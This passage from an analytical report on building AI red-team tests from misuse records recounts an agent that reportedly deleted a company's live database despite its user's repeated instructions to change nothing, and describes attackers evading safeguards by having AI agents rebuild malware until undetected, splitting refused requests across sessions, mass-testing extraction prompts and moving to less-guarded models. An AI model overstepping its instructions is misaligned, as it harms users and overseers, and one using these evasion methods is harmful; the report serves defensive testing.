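Anthropic also looked for biological research without waiting for an alert. It reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential, meaning the results could serve peaceful or harmful ends.

The classifier was meant to stop novices from getting help with known catastrophic weapons, so its alarms reveal little about experts who design new toxins, however many there are. In a sweep, investigators choose a group of users and then read what the group did, whether or not anything set off an alarm. They can then calculate what share of the group misused the model. They also see the innocent projects, without which every scientist at a suspect institution would look like a threat.

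A sweep can also measure how often the classifier flags worrying work. Suppose investigators judged 7 of the 35 efforts to be worrying and found that the classifier had flagged 2 of them. Its detection probability for such work would be about 29%, though with only 7 cases the true figure could be far higher or lower. Anthropic hasn't published the numbers needed for this calculation. According to Gounder, it didn't disclose how many of the 35 had dual-use potential.

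The sweep covered only institutions that Anthropic already distrusted. It left out people who hid their employer well, because Anthropic couldn't connect their activity to an institution, and it couldn't recover conversations that nobody had stored. A random sample of biology conversations from all users would turn up far fewer worrying projects per hour of reading, but it could find kinds of misuse that nobody had suspected.

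### Priorities for harms with few recorded cases

AI companies were testing for biological misuse long before any of them published a case. They reasonably made it a priority because the worst outcome would be so bad. Suppose one analyst believes that the chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people is 1 in 1,000 each year, and another believes that it is 1 in a million. The first expects an average of 1,000 deaths a year and the second expects 1. Yet the probability of ten years without an attack is 99% if the first analyst is right and 99.999% if the second is, so a decade without one would be almost no help in choosing between the two estimates. For harms this rare, a company has to set its testing budget mainly by how severe the harm would be and what its models can do.

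Tests of a model's ability can provide some of the information lost when cases are missing. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested Claude on virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that it sometimes did better than specialists answering questions in their own fields. The team also argued that companies need to go beyond quizzes and study people attempting realistic tasks with a model's help.

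For models such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic aimed its safeguards mostly at novices who might try to recreate known weapons, because its evaluations had shown that these models were well below the level needed to help an expert. It no longer gives that assurance for its current models, and it launched Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a much wider range of biology.

All five cases involved trained scientists, some of whom worked for weeks, on projects with a plausible medical or scientific purpose. None involved a novice with a recipe for a known weapon. To cover such scientists, a red team would need working biologists as testers and would have to give them weeks. It would measure how much faster and better they worked than similar scientists without the model, which can't be measured by counting the forbidden questions the model answers. It would also check whether the company's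 investigators noticed the project at all, since there may be no single message that warrants blocking. Testers could use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous organisms so that the test doesn't itself produce dangerous knowledge.

The novice tests should stay. The absence of novices from the five published cases might mean that few try, that classifiers stop them at the first question, or that Anthropic found them too ordinary to describe. If the classifiers are the reason, dropping the tests that keep them working would risk letting novices through.

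### The case for changing little

Several experts think the five cases show much less than the headlines suggested. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody can determine from them how, if at all, the research was related to a state weapons programme. The pathogens already circulate and make people ill, so scientists have good reason to study them, and the US military also funds research on infectious diseases. Koblentz accepted that hiding from Anthropic could be a sign of secret weapons work, but said it could equally be the behaviour of ambitious scientists who can't get the best tools legally. To tell the difference, he would want the researchers' publications, their funding, and independent evidence that the country has a weapons programme, hardly any of which is in a chat log.

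Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence who read the report before its release, was more alarmed. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes him calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". His description goes further than Anthropic's account. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that Anthropic didn't know whether anyone meant to weaponise the chikungunya research, although he found such work at a military institution concerning.

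Koblentz has the stronger argument about intent. The cases don't justify a higher estimate of how many countries are building biological weapons, or a rate of any kind. Anthropic also has an interest in how people read them, because the cases support its regional restrictions and its plan for trusted-user programmes.

The changes to red teaming don't depend on the researchers' intent, however. Even if all five were innocent, they got sustained expert help through accounts that Anthropic had not approved, and in the toxin projects the classifier mostly didn't interfere. Someone with worse motives could have sent the same messages and got the same answers. Like Wald's dummy bullets, such innocent users show what gets through without doing damage.

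The doubts do affect how much a company should be willing to spend and how much it should burden others. Five ambiguous cases are enough to justify the money and staff time for a few long tests with hired biologists, but they are far too little evidence to justify blocking all research on toxins or immune evasion, which would take access away from thousands of honest scientists.

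## How attackers change after they are detected

When a company bans an account or blocks a request, the attacker has a reason to try something else. The company's records then describe what that attacker used to do. A red team that works from those records needs some idea of how fast attackers change and what they do instead.

### Tools that AI agents rebuilt

A group of Russian-speaking spies who reached their targets through hotel Wi-Fi had automated its response to detection. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and thinks it matches Midnight Blizzard. Western intelligence agencies attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers.

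Its AI agents checked whether security products had flagged any of its malware. If one had, the agents changed the program and rechecked it until no product flagged it. The new version then went into use. People stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. Anthropic doesn't say when this process began or how long it lasted, only that its whole report covers December 2025 to August 2026.

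Rebuilding malware used to take programmers' time, so each detection slowed the attacker down. Suppose a security company takes 10 days to detect each new version of a tool, and the attacker's programmers take 10 days to replace it. The tool is out of action half the time. If AI agents replace it in an hour, it is out of action for 1 hour in every 241, or 0.4% of the time. Halving the detection time to 5 days would raise that to only 0.8%.

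Those numbers are invented, because Anthropic doesn't report how quickly the agents worked or how many versions they made. Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", but it adds that attackers can outrun detection "at least in theory". That caution is right, because the agents could check only against the security products they had access to, and they couldn't stop Anthropic from banning the accounts they ran on.

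How long a record stays useful therefore depends on what it describes. A file fingerprint identifies one version of a program, so it may be useless after the next rebuild. The fact that the group steals email from drone manufacturers will probably matter for years, because Russian intelligence will go on wanting that email. A record of how the agents rebuild their programs should also stay useful longer than any fingerprint, since at some point a model has to change a program because security software flagged it. A red team could give a coding agent a harmless file that triggers security software, ask it to keep changing the file until the alerts stop, and see whether the model refuses and whether the company's monitoring detects the attempt.

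### New wording and new accounts

Attackers also adapt to an AI company's own defences, and refusals help them because each one comes back within seconds and costs almost nothing. One AI lab wanted to train its own model on Claude's internal reasoning, a form of copying known as distillation. It sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract the reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Even a 99.9% refusal rate, which a red team might have counted as a pass, would have left the lab with 12 techniques that worked.

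An Iranian attacker building malware got around refusals by splitting up the work. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the attacker spread smaller tasks over later sessions. The refused requests are the easy part of this case to detect, but they don't show what the attacker did next. A red team that starts from a blocked request should therefore continue for several more sessions, as the attacker did.

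Attackers learn less from silent monitoring because they can't easily tell that an investigator is reading their messages. After a ban, they may not know which message led to it.

Many attackers return after a ban, as the operator of the biology platform did within days. Anthropic attributes the largest distillation campaign it has recorded to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which used two main pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool, of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Other attackers return through someone else's account. Extortionists linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters ran attacks for about three weeks with an API key stolen from a victim.

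If an attacker returns on a new account and works in the same way, a description of the method is still useful for detection, even though the list of banned accounts is out of date. This is a reason to detect behaviour as well as names and addresses. A company can test how well it does this by banning one of its own testers and timing how long it takes to catch the tester on a new account.

### Moving to another company's model

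The clearest case of displacement involves Zhipu, a Chinese AI company known abroad as Z.ai. According to Anthropic, Zhipu wanted to copy the hacking skills of leading American models and first tried Claude Fable, but gave up because Fable's safeguards made the attempt unproductive. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker. So when Anthropic finds little misuse on Fable, that may be partly because people who tried to misuse it switched to other models, including other Claude models.

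Zhipu is a well-funded company with staff whose job is to compare models, so a petty criminal may behave differently. The account also comes from a competitor. The general accusation has some outside support, though not for this episode. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that, in the week of Anthropic's report, three US agencies accused Chinese AI companies of systematically copying American models.

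Other cases are harder to interpret. OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan operation was about an operator who had returned to OpenAI's service, and Anthropic then found the same kind of activity on Claude. The operator may have turned to Claude after a ban or may have used both services all along. Deepwatch, a security company, described suspected state hackers who used a DeepSeek model for reasoning and Claude Code to carry out commands. They had no need to leave either one, and Anthropic could see at most part of their work. In November 2025, Anthropic said that it could see only how people used Claude, but that attackers were probably using other leading models in similar ways.

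Attackers don't always know which model they are using. One fraudulent reseller advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Anthropic also found that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. One of those customers, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a particular person's movements. An attacker who left Claude for Kimi to avoid American monitoring could therefore have ended up back in Anthropic's records.

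### Models that no company monitors

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. No provider sees the requests or can ban the user, so misuse there produces no telemetry.

A few people who used open models came to Anthropic's attention because they were also using Claude. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service that covered about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the design work but not the surveillance. A Chinese defence researcher connected targeting software to a self-hosted model while still using Claude to develop it. Neither case is evidence that detection drives attackers to open models, since both people seem to have had local models before Anthropic banned them. An attacker who switched completely to open models after a ban would leave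 no further trace in any AI company's records, so this is the hardest of the four responses to document.

There is better evidence that switching is getting easier. According to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), researchers said in July that open-weight models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading American models, which gives attackers more options outside monitored services. Underground markets were also selling custom models and models with broken safeguards.

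Misuse through resold access to a monitored model is easier to detect than misuse of an open model, because the requests still reach the provider's servers. With an open model, the only evidence may be on the victims' computers.

The developer of an open model can't ban anyone after releasing it, so it has to limit misuse beforehand. Removing hacking material from the training data may not be enough if the developer also uses distillation, which means training the model on a leading model's answers. The leading model's safeguards don't carry over, and Anthropic found that a model trained this way could gain dangerous hacking or biology abilities even when the answers contained little about either subject.

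A company can't monitor how people use open models, but its red team can download them and run the same tests on them. If the best open model does a task almost as well as the company's own, a determined attacker loses little by switching. If the company's model is far better, blocking the task prevents more harm, so the block deserves more testing. Safeguards are still worth keeping where an open model is good enough, because running a large model takes money and some skill, and many attackers won't bother.

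### Why recorded misuse might fall

Suppose a company records 300 cases of some kind of misuse in one month and 150 the next. Attackers may have given up (deterrence), gone elsewhere (displacement) or learned to avoid detection. In this invented example, all three lead to the same count:

| | Attempts on this service | Attempts elsewhere | Detection probability | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
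| Before | 1,000 | 0 | 30% | 300 |
| Deterrence | 500 | 0 | 30% | 150 |
| Displacement | 500 | 500 | 30% | 150 |
| Better hiding | 1,000 | 0 | 15% | 150 |

Planted tests can show whether attackers have become better at hiding, because the company knows how many tests it sent and can see whether it still catches, for example, 30% of them. However, the tests have to imitate attackers' current methods. If the testers keep using last year's wording, the company may still catch 30% of the tests while catching half as many real attackers as before.

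A company needs outside information to tell deterrence from displacement. If other providers see more of the same misuse just as it falls on one service, attackers have probably moved. That conclusion is stronger if the companies can match particular operators, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in Kenya. When attackers move to open models, no provider sees an increase, so the only remaining evidence is of harm, such as victims' reports and the findings of investigators who respond to break-ins. If that harm stays level while every provider records less misuse, deterrence is a poor explanation. This evidence arrives late, though, and a victim often can't tell whether the attacker used AI.

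In *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya interpreted the fall in phishing among Anthropic's 832 banned accounts as attackers moving away from phishing. The firm also pointed out that capable attackers may use open models or other providers, which would explain the fall equally well. Verizon's figure for phishing's share of breaches held steady, but it can't show which explanation is right, because AI-assisted phishing could have fallen or risen considerably without changing it.

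The number of published cases might also fall only because a company is tired of bad publicity. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warned that companies will stop sharing such cases unless someone rewards or requires it. Martin notes that Anthropic's September report has no overall figures on how much misuse the company detects, so readers have only the published cases to go by.

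### A game with two routes

A simple game shows how displacement affects test priorities. An attacker can misuse a model by route A or route B, which are worth 10 and 6 to the attacker if undefended. The company has a fixed amount of effort for red-team tests and the repairs that follow. It puts a share *x* into A and the rest into B, and each route loses value in proportion to the effort spent on it. Route A is then worth 10(1 − *x*) and route B is worth 6*x*.

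Suppose the company has recorded only A and puts all its effort there, so *x* = 1. Route A is now worth nothing to the attacker, who takes route B, which is worth 6. The company's records of A drop to zero, so its effort appears to have succeeded.

The best split makes the two routes equally attractive:

10(1 − *x*) = 6*x*, so *x* = 0.625

Each route is then worth 3.75 to the attacker. Any other split would put less effort on one of the routes, and the attacker could take that route for more than 3.75. A company that doesn't know what either route is worth could still split its effort equally, which would hold the attacker to 5, compared with 6 when all the effort follows the record.

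The game assumes that the attacker knows how the company has divided its effort, or can find out by trying both routes, and loses nothing by switching. It also assumes that the company knows B exists.

Switching usually takes effort. If learning B takes effort worth 2 to an attacker who is used to A, then B is worth only 6*x* − 2. The best share for A rises to 0.75, and the attacker gets 2.5. If the effort is worth 6 or more, nobody leaves A, and the company should put everything there. AI is probably making switching easier. GTG-20006 had agents to rebuild its tools, and the biology platform needed only some code to send refused questions to another model.

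Some attackers stick to the same route out of habit. Suppose a share *h* of attackers always use A, and the rest choose the better route. If all the effort goes to A, the habitual attackers get nothing and the others get 6, for an average of 6(1 − *h*). The 0.625 split gives everyone 3.75, so putting all the effort on A is better for the defender when *h* is more than 0.375. If half of attackers are habitual, the average is 3 instead of 3.75.

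So following the record can be the right policy if at least three in eight attackers won't change tactics. Many criminals may keep the same tactics. The researchers who spoke to Axios said a lack of incentive to change was one reason criminals had held back from using AI, though they thought this barrier was weakening.

The company can't estimate *h* from its records of A, because operators who moved to B no longer appear in them and everyone who remains looks habitual. It could instead block a route, track the operators it can identify, and count how many try that route again. This estimate would still be too high if operators who change their methods are harder to identify.

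### When attackers know more than defenders

Terrorism analysts had a similar argument after the attacks of September 2001. The US Department of Homeland Security had adopted probabilistic risk assessment, a method that originated in the study of nuclear reactor accidents. Its analysts multiplied their estimates of the probability of an attack, the probability that it would succeed, and the damage it would do. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, objected that terrorists, unlike reactors, can change their plans in response to the assessment.

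Experts might rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. A terrorist who learns the ranking could avoid the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. If the terrorist then picks the middle one, the attacks the experts thought most likely never happen. AI companies keep most of their test priorities secret, but attackers can learn something about them from refusals and threat reports.

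Secrecy doesn't remove the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and a successful attack on an unprepared target kills a million people. The defender can save 900,000 of them by preparing fully for one attack, or 800,000 by preparing partly for both. The attacker seems likely to choose B, and if so, preparing for B alone saves an average of 540,000 lives.

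Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 40% chance that it won't, in which case the attacker turns to A. Preparing for B alone still saves 540,000 lives on average, but preparing for both saves 576,000:

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

If the attacker can't find out, preparing for both saves only 480,000, and concentrating on B is the better choice after all. The choice therefore depends on what the attacker can learn, which the defender's estimates leave out. People who misuse AI can learn a lot, since trying a request takes little effort.

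Past success rates can mislead as well. Brown and Cox give these invented figures for elite and ordinary attackers:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better than A for both kinds of attacker, and its overall success rate is low only because the elite rarely tried it. A defender who sees only the bottom row will strengthen the defences against A, and if that pushes the elite towards B, more attacks will succeed. A misuse record that lists methods without the attackers' skill has the same flaw as the bottom row, because a method can look harmless when only beginners have tried it.

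Brown and Cox recommend hedging, which means choosing the defence that does best in the worst case across everything the attacker might know. The 0.625 split in the two-route game is one such hedge.

Barry Ezell, who had defended the multiplication method, replied with a co-author that these were toy examples and that there was no proof the alternatives would work on real problems. He added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that one counterexample disproves a general claim, and that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have.

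Both answers are sound, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the method fails in practice. If enough attackers act out of habit, past frequencies could be a decent guide most of the time. Ezell's point about analysts is also stronger for AI companies than it was for terrorism, because attackers sometimes explain their plans to the model. Anthropic knew why Zhipu's employees had switched models, for example, but it doesn't have this kind of information about people who have left its service.

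The two sides also argued about a system built for DARPA, the US military's research agency, to forecast political crises. Ezell cited its targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation by Sean O'Brien in which crude models that relied mainly on events in the previous period came close to those targets. Such models were useless in practice because they missed the start and end of every conflict. A test plan copied from last year's misuse could score well on the same kind of measure, since many attackers repeat their methods. A harder check would be to take the methods the company first recorded this year and count how many its red team had already tested.

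## Tests led by intelligence and tests built on a hypothetical attacker

Financial regulators have spent more than a decade working out how closely a security test should follow real attacks. In the UK and the EU, large banks hire testers who copy the criminals and spies thought most likely to target them. Some AI safety researchers start from an imagined attacker instead. The AI company decides what skills and money this attacker has, even if nobody like that has appeared in its records.

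### How banks arrange attacks on themselves

The British scheme, CBEST, began in 2014. Under the Bank of England's guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, an independent threat intelligence company works out who might attack the bank being tested and how. An independent testing company then carries out the attack on the systems the bank uses every day. A few senior managers run the exercise for the bank, and a regulator oversees it. Nobody else at the bank knows about the test, because staff who expected an attack would be more alert than usual.

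The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) has similar roles. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes such tests compulsory for significant banks at least every three years, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), under which intelligence becomes an attack in five steps:

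1. The bank lists its critical functions and proposes which ones to test, and the authority approves the choice.
2. Over about four weeks, an outside provider studies the groups likely to attack the bank and what they could find out about it, such as leaked passwords, vulnerable software and information for sale on the dark web.
3. The provider proposes scenarios with different attackers and methods. The head of the bank's control team picks at least three, after hearing from the testers about what is feasible and from the authority's test managers.
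4. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks.
5. The defenders learn about the test and replay it with the testers, and the bank plans its repairs.

At most one of the chosen scenarios may depart from the intelligence and use a forward-looking or even fictional threat. A bank that runs the minimum of three scenarios must therefore base at least two on identified threats. The provider's scenarios must also include interrupted services, altered data and leaked information, even if the bank's attackers mostly steal data.

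These rules avoid one weakness of misuse telemetry. A bank that has never caught an intruder still gets realistic scenarios, because the provider looks at threats to the whole sector and at the bank's exposed weaknesses. The provider must come from outside the bank even when the testers are the bank's own staff. An AI company that plans tests from its own banned accounts has no such outside provider. However, intelligence about a whole sector also depends on attacks that somebody noticed.

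The rules also let the control team give testers who get stuck a "leg-up", meaning information or access that lets them go on to the next stage. Otherwise a strong outer defence would leave everything behind it untested. The Bank of England's guide makes a similar case for simulating malicious insiders, because defences inside a network may be weaker than those at its edge. An AI company could do the same by giving a tester an account that has already passed its identity checks, or a model that doesn't refuse requests, to see whether its monitoring detects what the tester does next.

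### What the bank tests found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments, in which testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. The testers most often imitated state-backed hackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders. The most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, an insider, or staff tricked into helping the attacker.

Many of the weaknesses they exploited were basic. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets, administrators left software unpatched, and some helpdesks barely checked who was calling. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024) lists much the same problems, including weak passwords and important systems without a second login check.

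It is hard to tell from these results how much the intelligence helped. Real spies do exploit weak passwords, so the findings are realistic, but a competent tester without access to the intelligence would probably have found many of the same passwords. Neither report compares the two kinds of test. There is also no count of failed attempts alongside the 469 successes, so the success rate is unknown. The intelligence may have mattered more for choosing which systems to attack and for persuading directors that the threat was real, but the published results can't confirm that.

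The Bank warns firms not to assume that its 2024 observations cover the entire threat landscape. It also urges them to change providers between tests, since a firm that keeps the same one will keep getting that provider's methods.

The Bank of England tests for some risks without starting from known attackers. *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes a voluntary exercise, launched by the Bank in April 2026, that explores disruption at a cloud provider and other outside suppliers. Such a failure could hit many firms at once, so waiting for a record of them would be a poor way to prepare.

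### A safety case built around a novice

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one for an imaginary company in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Without safeguards, the company's model could help someone cause large-scale harm, and the company wants to show that its safeguards keep the expected harm below a set threshold.

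The attacker in this argument is a novice, meaning someone acting alone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

Experts on the threat first write harmful requests that cover each stage of the attack. The people who build the safeguards don't see these requests, so they can't tune the safeguards to them. A red team then tries to get the model to answer. Its members include contractors whom the company hires for their skill at evading safeguards and pays for success. They may use anything a real novice could, including other AI models and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) sold on black markets. They own no shares in the company, because a shareholder might want the model to pass.

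The company records how many requests each tester gets answered and how long it takes. When a tester would have lost their account, the company tells them and adds a time penalty instead of banning them, so that testers don't spend their time opening new accounts. It estimates the penalty using a separate team that tries to get round bans and identity checks.

To turn this delay into an estimate of harm, Clymer and colleagues use an uplift model. In simplified form:

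expected harm per year = attempts per year × average chance of success × harm per success

The chance of success depends on how long attackers persist. Suppose a novice can use *Q* answers a day from an unprotected model, and that getting *r* answers out of the protected model takes *E*(*r*) days of evasion. The novice then needs this many days:

*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)

After that time, the novice has the same chance of success as someone who spent *r*/*Q* days with the unprotected model. Safeguards reduce the risk because some people give up before then.

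Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 novices a year each work for 100 days, and that each success kills 1,000 people. An unprotected model gives two useful answers a day, and evading a protected model's safeguards adds half a day per answer. A novice with the protected model therefore gets only as far in 100 days as one with the unprotected model gets in 50. Assume this cuts the chance of success from 10% to 3%.

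| Situation | Chance of success per attempt | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 1% | 100 |
| Unprotected model | 10% | 1,000 |
| Protected model | 3% | 300 |

The protected model adds 200 expected deaths a year, and the company would compare that figure with its threshold.

The company keeps testing after release, because outsiders may find and share a jailbreak that works on any request. Clymer and colleagues simulated this with example figures, and the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a company that commits to fixing problems within one month would have time to spare. The argument fits slow projects such as weapons development much better than harms that need only a few requests, which they leave as an open question. Threats with many possible routes are also difficult, since no set of requests is likely to cover every route.

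### Where real incidents could check the argument

Seven steps of the safety case depend on expert judgement. A company with misuse records could use them to check several of these steps, as well as two more that rest on other evidence.

| Assumption | Support in the safety case | What records could add |
|---|---|---|
| Only novices on one route to harm matter | Experts' reading of capability tests | Cases of skilled users or other routes |
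| The test requests resemble real ones | Expert judgement | Requests from banned accounts |
| Bans cost attackers time | A separate red team, with adjustments by experts | Time between a ban and the user's return |
| The number of attempts per year | Expert estimates | A minimum number |
| The company can fix problems in a month | A written policy | How long past fixes took |

Anthropic's five biology cases raise doubts about the first three. The cases involved trained scientists, so a company would need a separate argument about experts. Some of the help was with grant applications and progress reports, which a list of forbidden technical questions might leave out. The time penalty for a ban could also be close to zero for a reseller's customers, who may not have to open new accounts themselves.

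The estimate of harm depends on the number of attempts as much as on anything the red team measures. In the invented example, a company that had detected 30 serious attempts in a year would know that the experts' figure of 10 was too low, and the added harm would be at least 600 deaths instead of 200. The company would learn much less from detecting two attempts, because the true number could be 2, 10 or 50.

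Records can also understate how long attackers would persist. If the company bans someone on the third day, the record shows a three-day project, but that person might otherwise have carried on for months. Averaging such records would make novices look less determined than they are.

A single incident can still overturn the safety case. If the fastest tester took 20 days to get a set of answers and a real novice did it in two, the test overstated how well the safeguards work. A year with no such incident is weak support for the test, because the company may have failed to detect one.

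### The case for copying real attackers

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming should become a branch of cybersecurity red teaming, whose defining feature is imitating realistic adversaries. Attackers look for the weakest part of a system, whether that is the AI model or the software around it. A tester who only writes prompts could miss an unprotected database next to the model.

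They support this with a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cybersecurity red teams. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but none described scanning the wider system or exploiting its ordinary software. None of the cybersecurity papers described an attack on an AI component. Published papers may not accurately reflect what red teams do at work, but a split this complete is unlikely to result only from which work gets published.

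Microsoft's red team came to a similar view after testing more than 100 generative AI products. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that simple methods often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and that real attackers tend to prefer the simple methods. In one case, a video-processing application had a security hole in an outdated software component, which no test of the model's answers would have found.

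A red team that copies real attacks also doesn't have to argue that they are plausible. If managers say that nobody would bother to split a scam between three AI services, a tester can point to people who did. And if a defence fails against a method already in use, it will probably fail again soon, so it is worth repairing now.

People who disagree with Sinha and colleagues think that AI is fundamentally different from ordinary software, and that cybersecurity's habits would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't respect the distinction. That is a good reason to test whole systems, but it doesn't settle how much to rely on past incidents, because a tester can look for a system's weakest point without knowing who attacked it before.

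Copying incidents too closely is a particular problem with AI because many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix, whereas a programmer can often remove an ordinary software flaw with a small change. Sinha and colleagues therefore advise security teams to treat such weaknesses as classes. A red team that repeats one recorded jailbreak word for word may find that the company has blocked little beyond that exact wording.

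### The case for inventing one

A company must decide whether to release a new model before the model has any misuse record. Records from older models are a poor substitute if the new model can do things the older ones couldn't. Nobody could have misused an ability that no model had, so the most important new tests may be for misuse that has not happened yet.

The argument is stronger for severe harms, since a company can't wait for an engineered pandemic before testing whether its model could help cause one. The bank rules address this with only one forward-looking scenario, but a bank's worst case is usually closer to past experience than an AI company's is.

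A fixed hypothetical attacker also makes results easier to compare. If the same kind of tester with the same budget needs 40 days to get past one model's safeguards and 10 days to get past the next model's, the safeguards have become weaker against that kind of attack. Scenarios based on the latest intelligence change each time, so a bank that does worse than it did three years ago may have weaker defences or may have faced a harder test.

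A company that tests against a hypothetical attacker can measure the wrong attacker very precisely. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their uplift model is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and they warn that piling on pessimistic assumptions can "cry wolf" and burden companies for no benefit. Their approach still uses some intelligence about real attackers' methods, because the red team keeps searching social media and black markets for new jailbreaks after release. Google DeepMind combined the two approaches differently in its cyber tests, using real misuse to choose which attacks to cover and ready-made puzzles as the tests.

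### A benchmark against 487 incidents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on what tests miss when their designers don't start from incidents. It collects 487 publicly disclosed events that involved AI agents and compares them with InjecAgent, a benchmark for prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them.

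InjecAgent combines 17 tools that a user might give an agent with 62 attacks to make 1,054 cases. Kumar and colleagues sorted these by attack surface, meaning the part or type of system exposed to attack. The cases covered three of the registry's twelve surfaces: 434 involved assistants for office work, 434 involved web-browsing agents, and 186 involved coding agents. None covered surfaces such as an agent's stored memory or groups of agents that work together. The number of cases can make the test seem more thorough than it is, because the same 62 attacks are repeated across a narrow range of settings.

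InjecAgent was designed to test one kind of attack, so it naturally leaves out others. The comparison also depends on how Kumar and colleagues matched the benchmark's tools to their list of surfaces, and it covers only one benchmark. A company that used InjecAgent as its only test of agents would have a serious gap in its testing, but the fault would lie with the company's choice of tests.

The registry is a less independent standard of comparison than its name suggests. Of the 487 records, 285 (59%) are researchers' demonstrations or responsibly disclosed flaws, and only 5 of those 285 led to actual harm, so the comparison is largely between one group of tests and another. A single research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in the main analysis, and the registry includes only what became public. One person assigned or settled the original labels, and a second reviewer could see those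 labels while checking them. Kumar and colleagues also work for a company that sells security products for agents. They state that the number of records in a category shouldn't set a benchmark's priorities.

The most useful finding concerns 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Red teams that imitate known criminals or an imagined novice attacker would miss such failures, because both approaches start with someone who wants to do harm. To catch them, a red team can test how the agent behaves when an ordinary user gives it a normal job with confusing permissions or a fault halfway through.

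### What 1,331 incidents involving children add

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed or endangered someone under 18, and records the failure most directly involved in each.

| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People, organisations or the setting of use | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
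| The model's own behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The mistake was an ordinary one, but it became dangerous because nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded. Testing only the detector's accuracy would not have revealed that this check was missing.

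Jiao and colleagues conclude that tests of models can't by themselves anticipate the harms most often reported for children. Their counts fit that conclusion, but they don't report running benchmarks against the incidents, so the study doesn't measure how many of the 1,331 incidents a good test would have caught. Some failures they place outside the model could show up in a model test. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The study classes this as misuse, yet a tester could easily have checked whether the app would accept a photograph of a child.

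The percentages are also provisional. Two coders agreed only moderately on the type of failure, scoring 0.67 on a scale where researchers usually want more than 0.80 for firm conclusions. They had particular trouble separating improper use from malicious use, an important distinction for a misuse red team. Public reports are more likely to cover sudden, shocking events than a child's slow dependence on a chatbot. Each incident is also assigned only one main failure, so a case involving both a weak model and a careless school is counted under only one of those causes.

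Both studies provide good evidence of gaps in model tests and attack-only tests. Neither checked whether a set of tests built from incidents predicts later harm better than a set built without them, which is the experiment needed to resolve the dispute.

### What the law requires of AI companies

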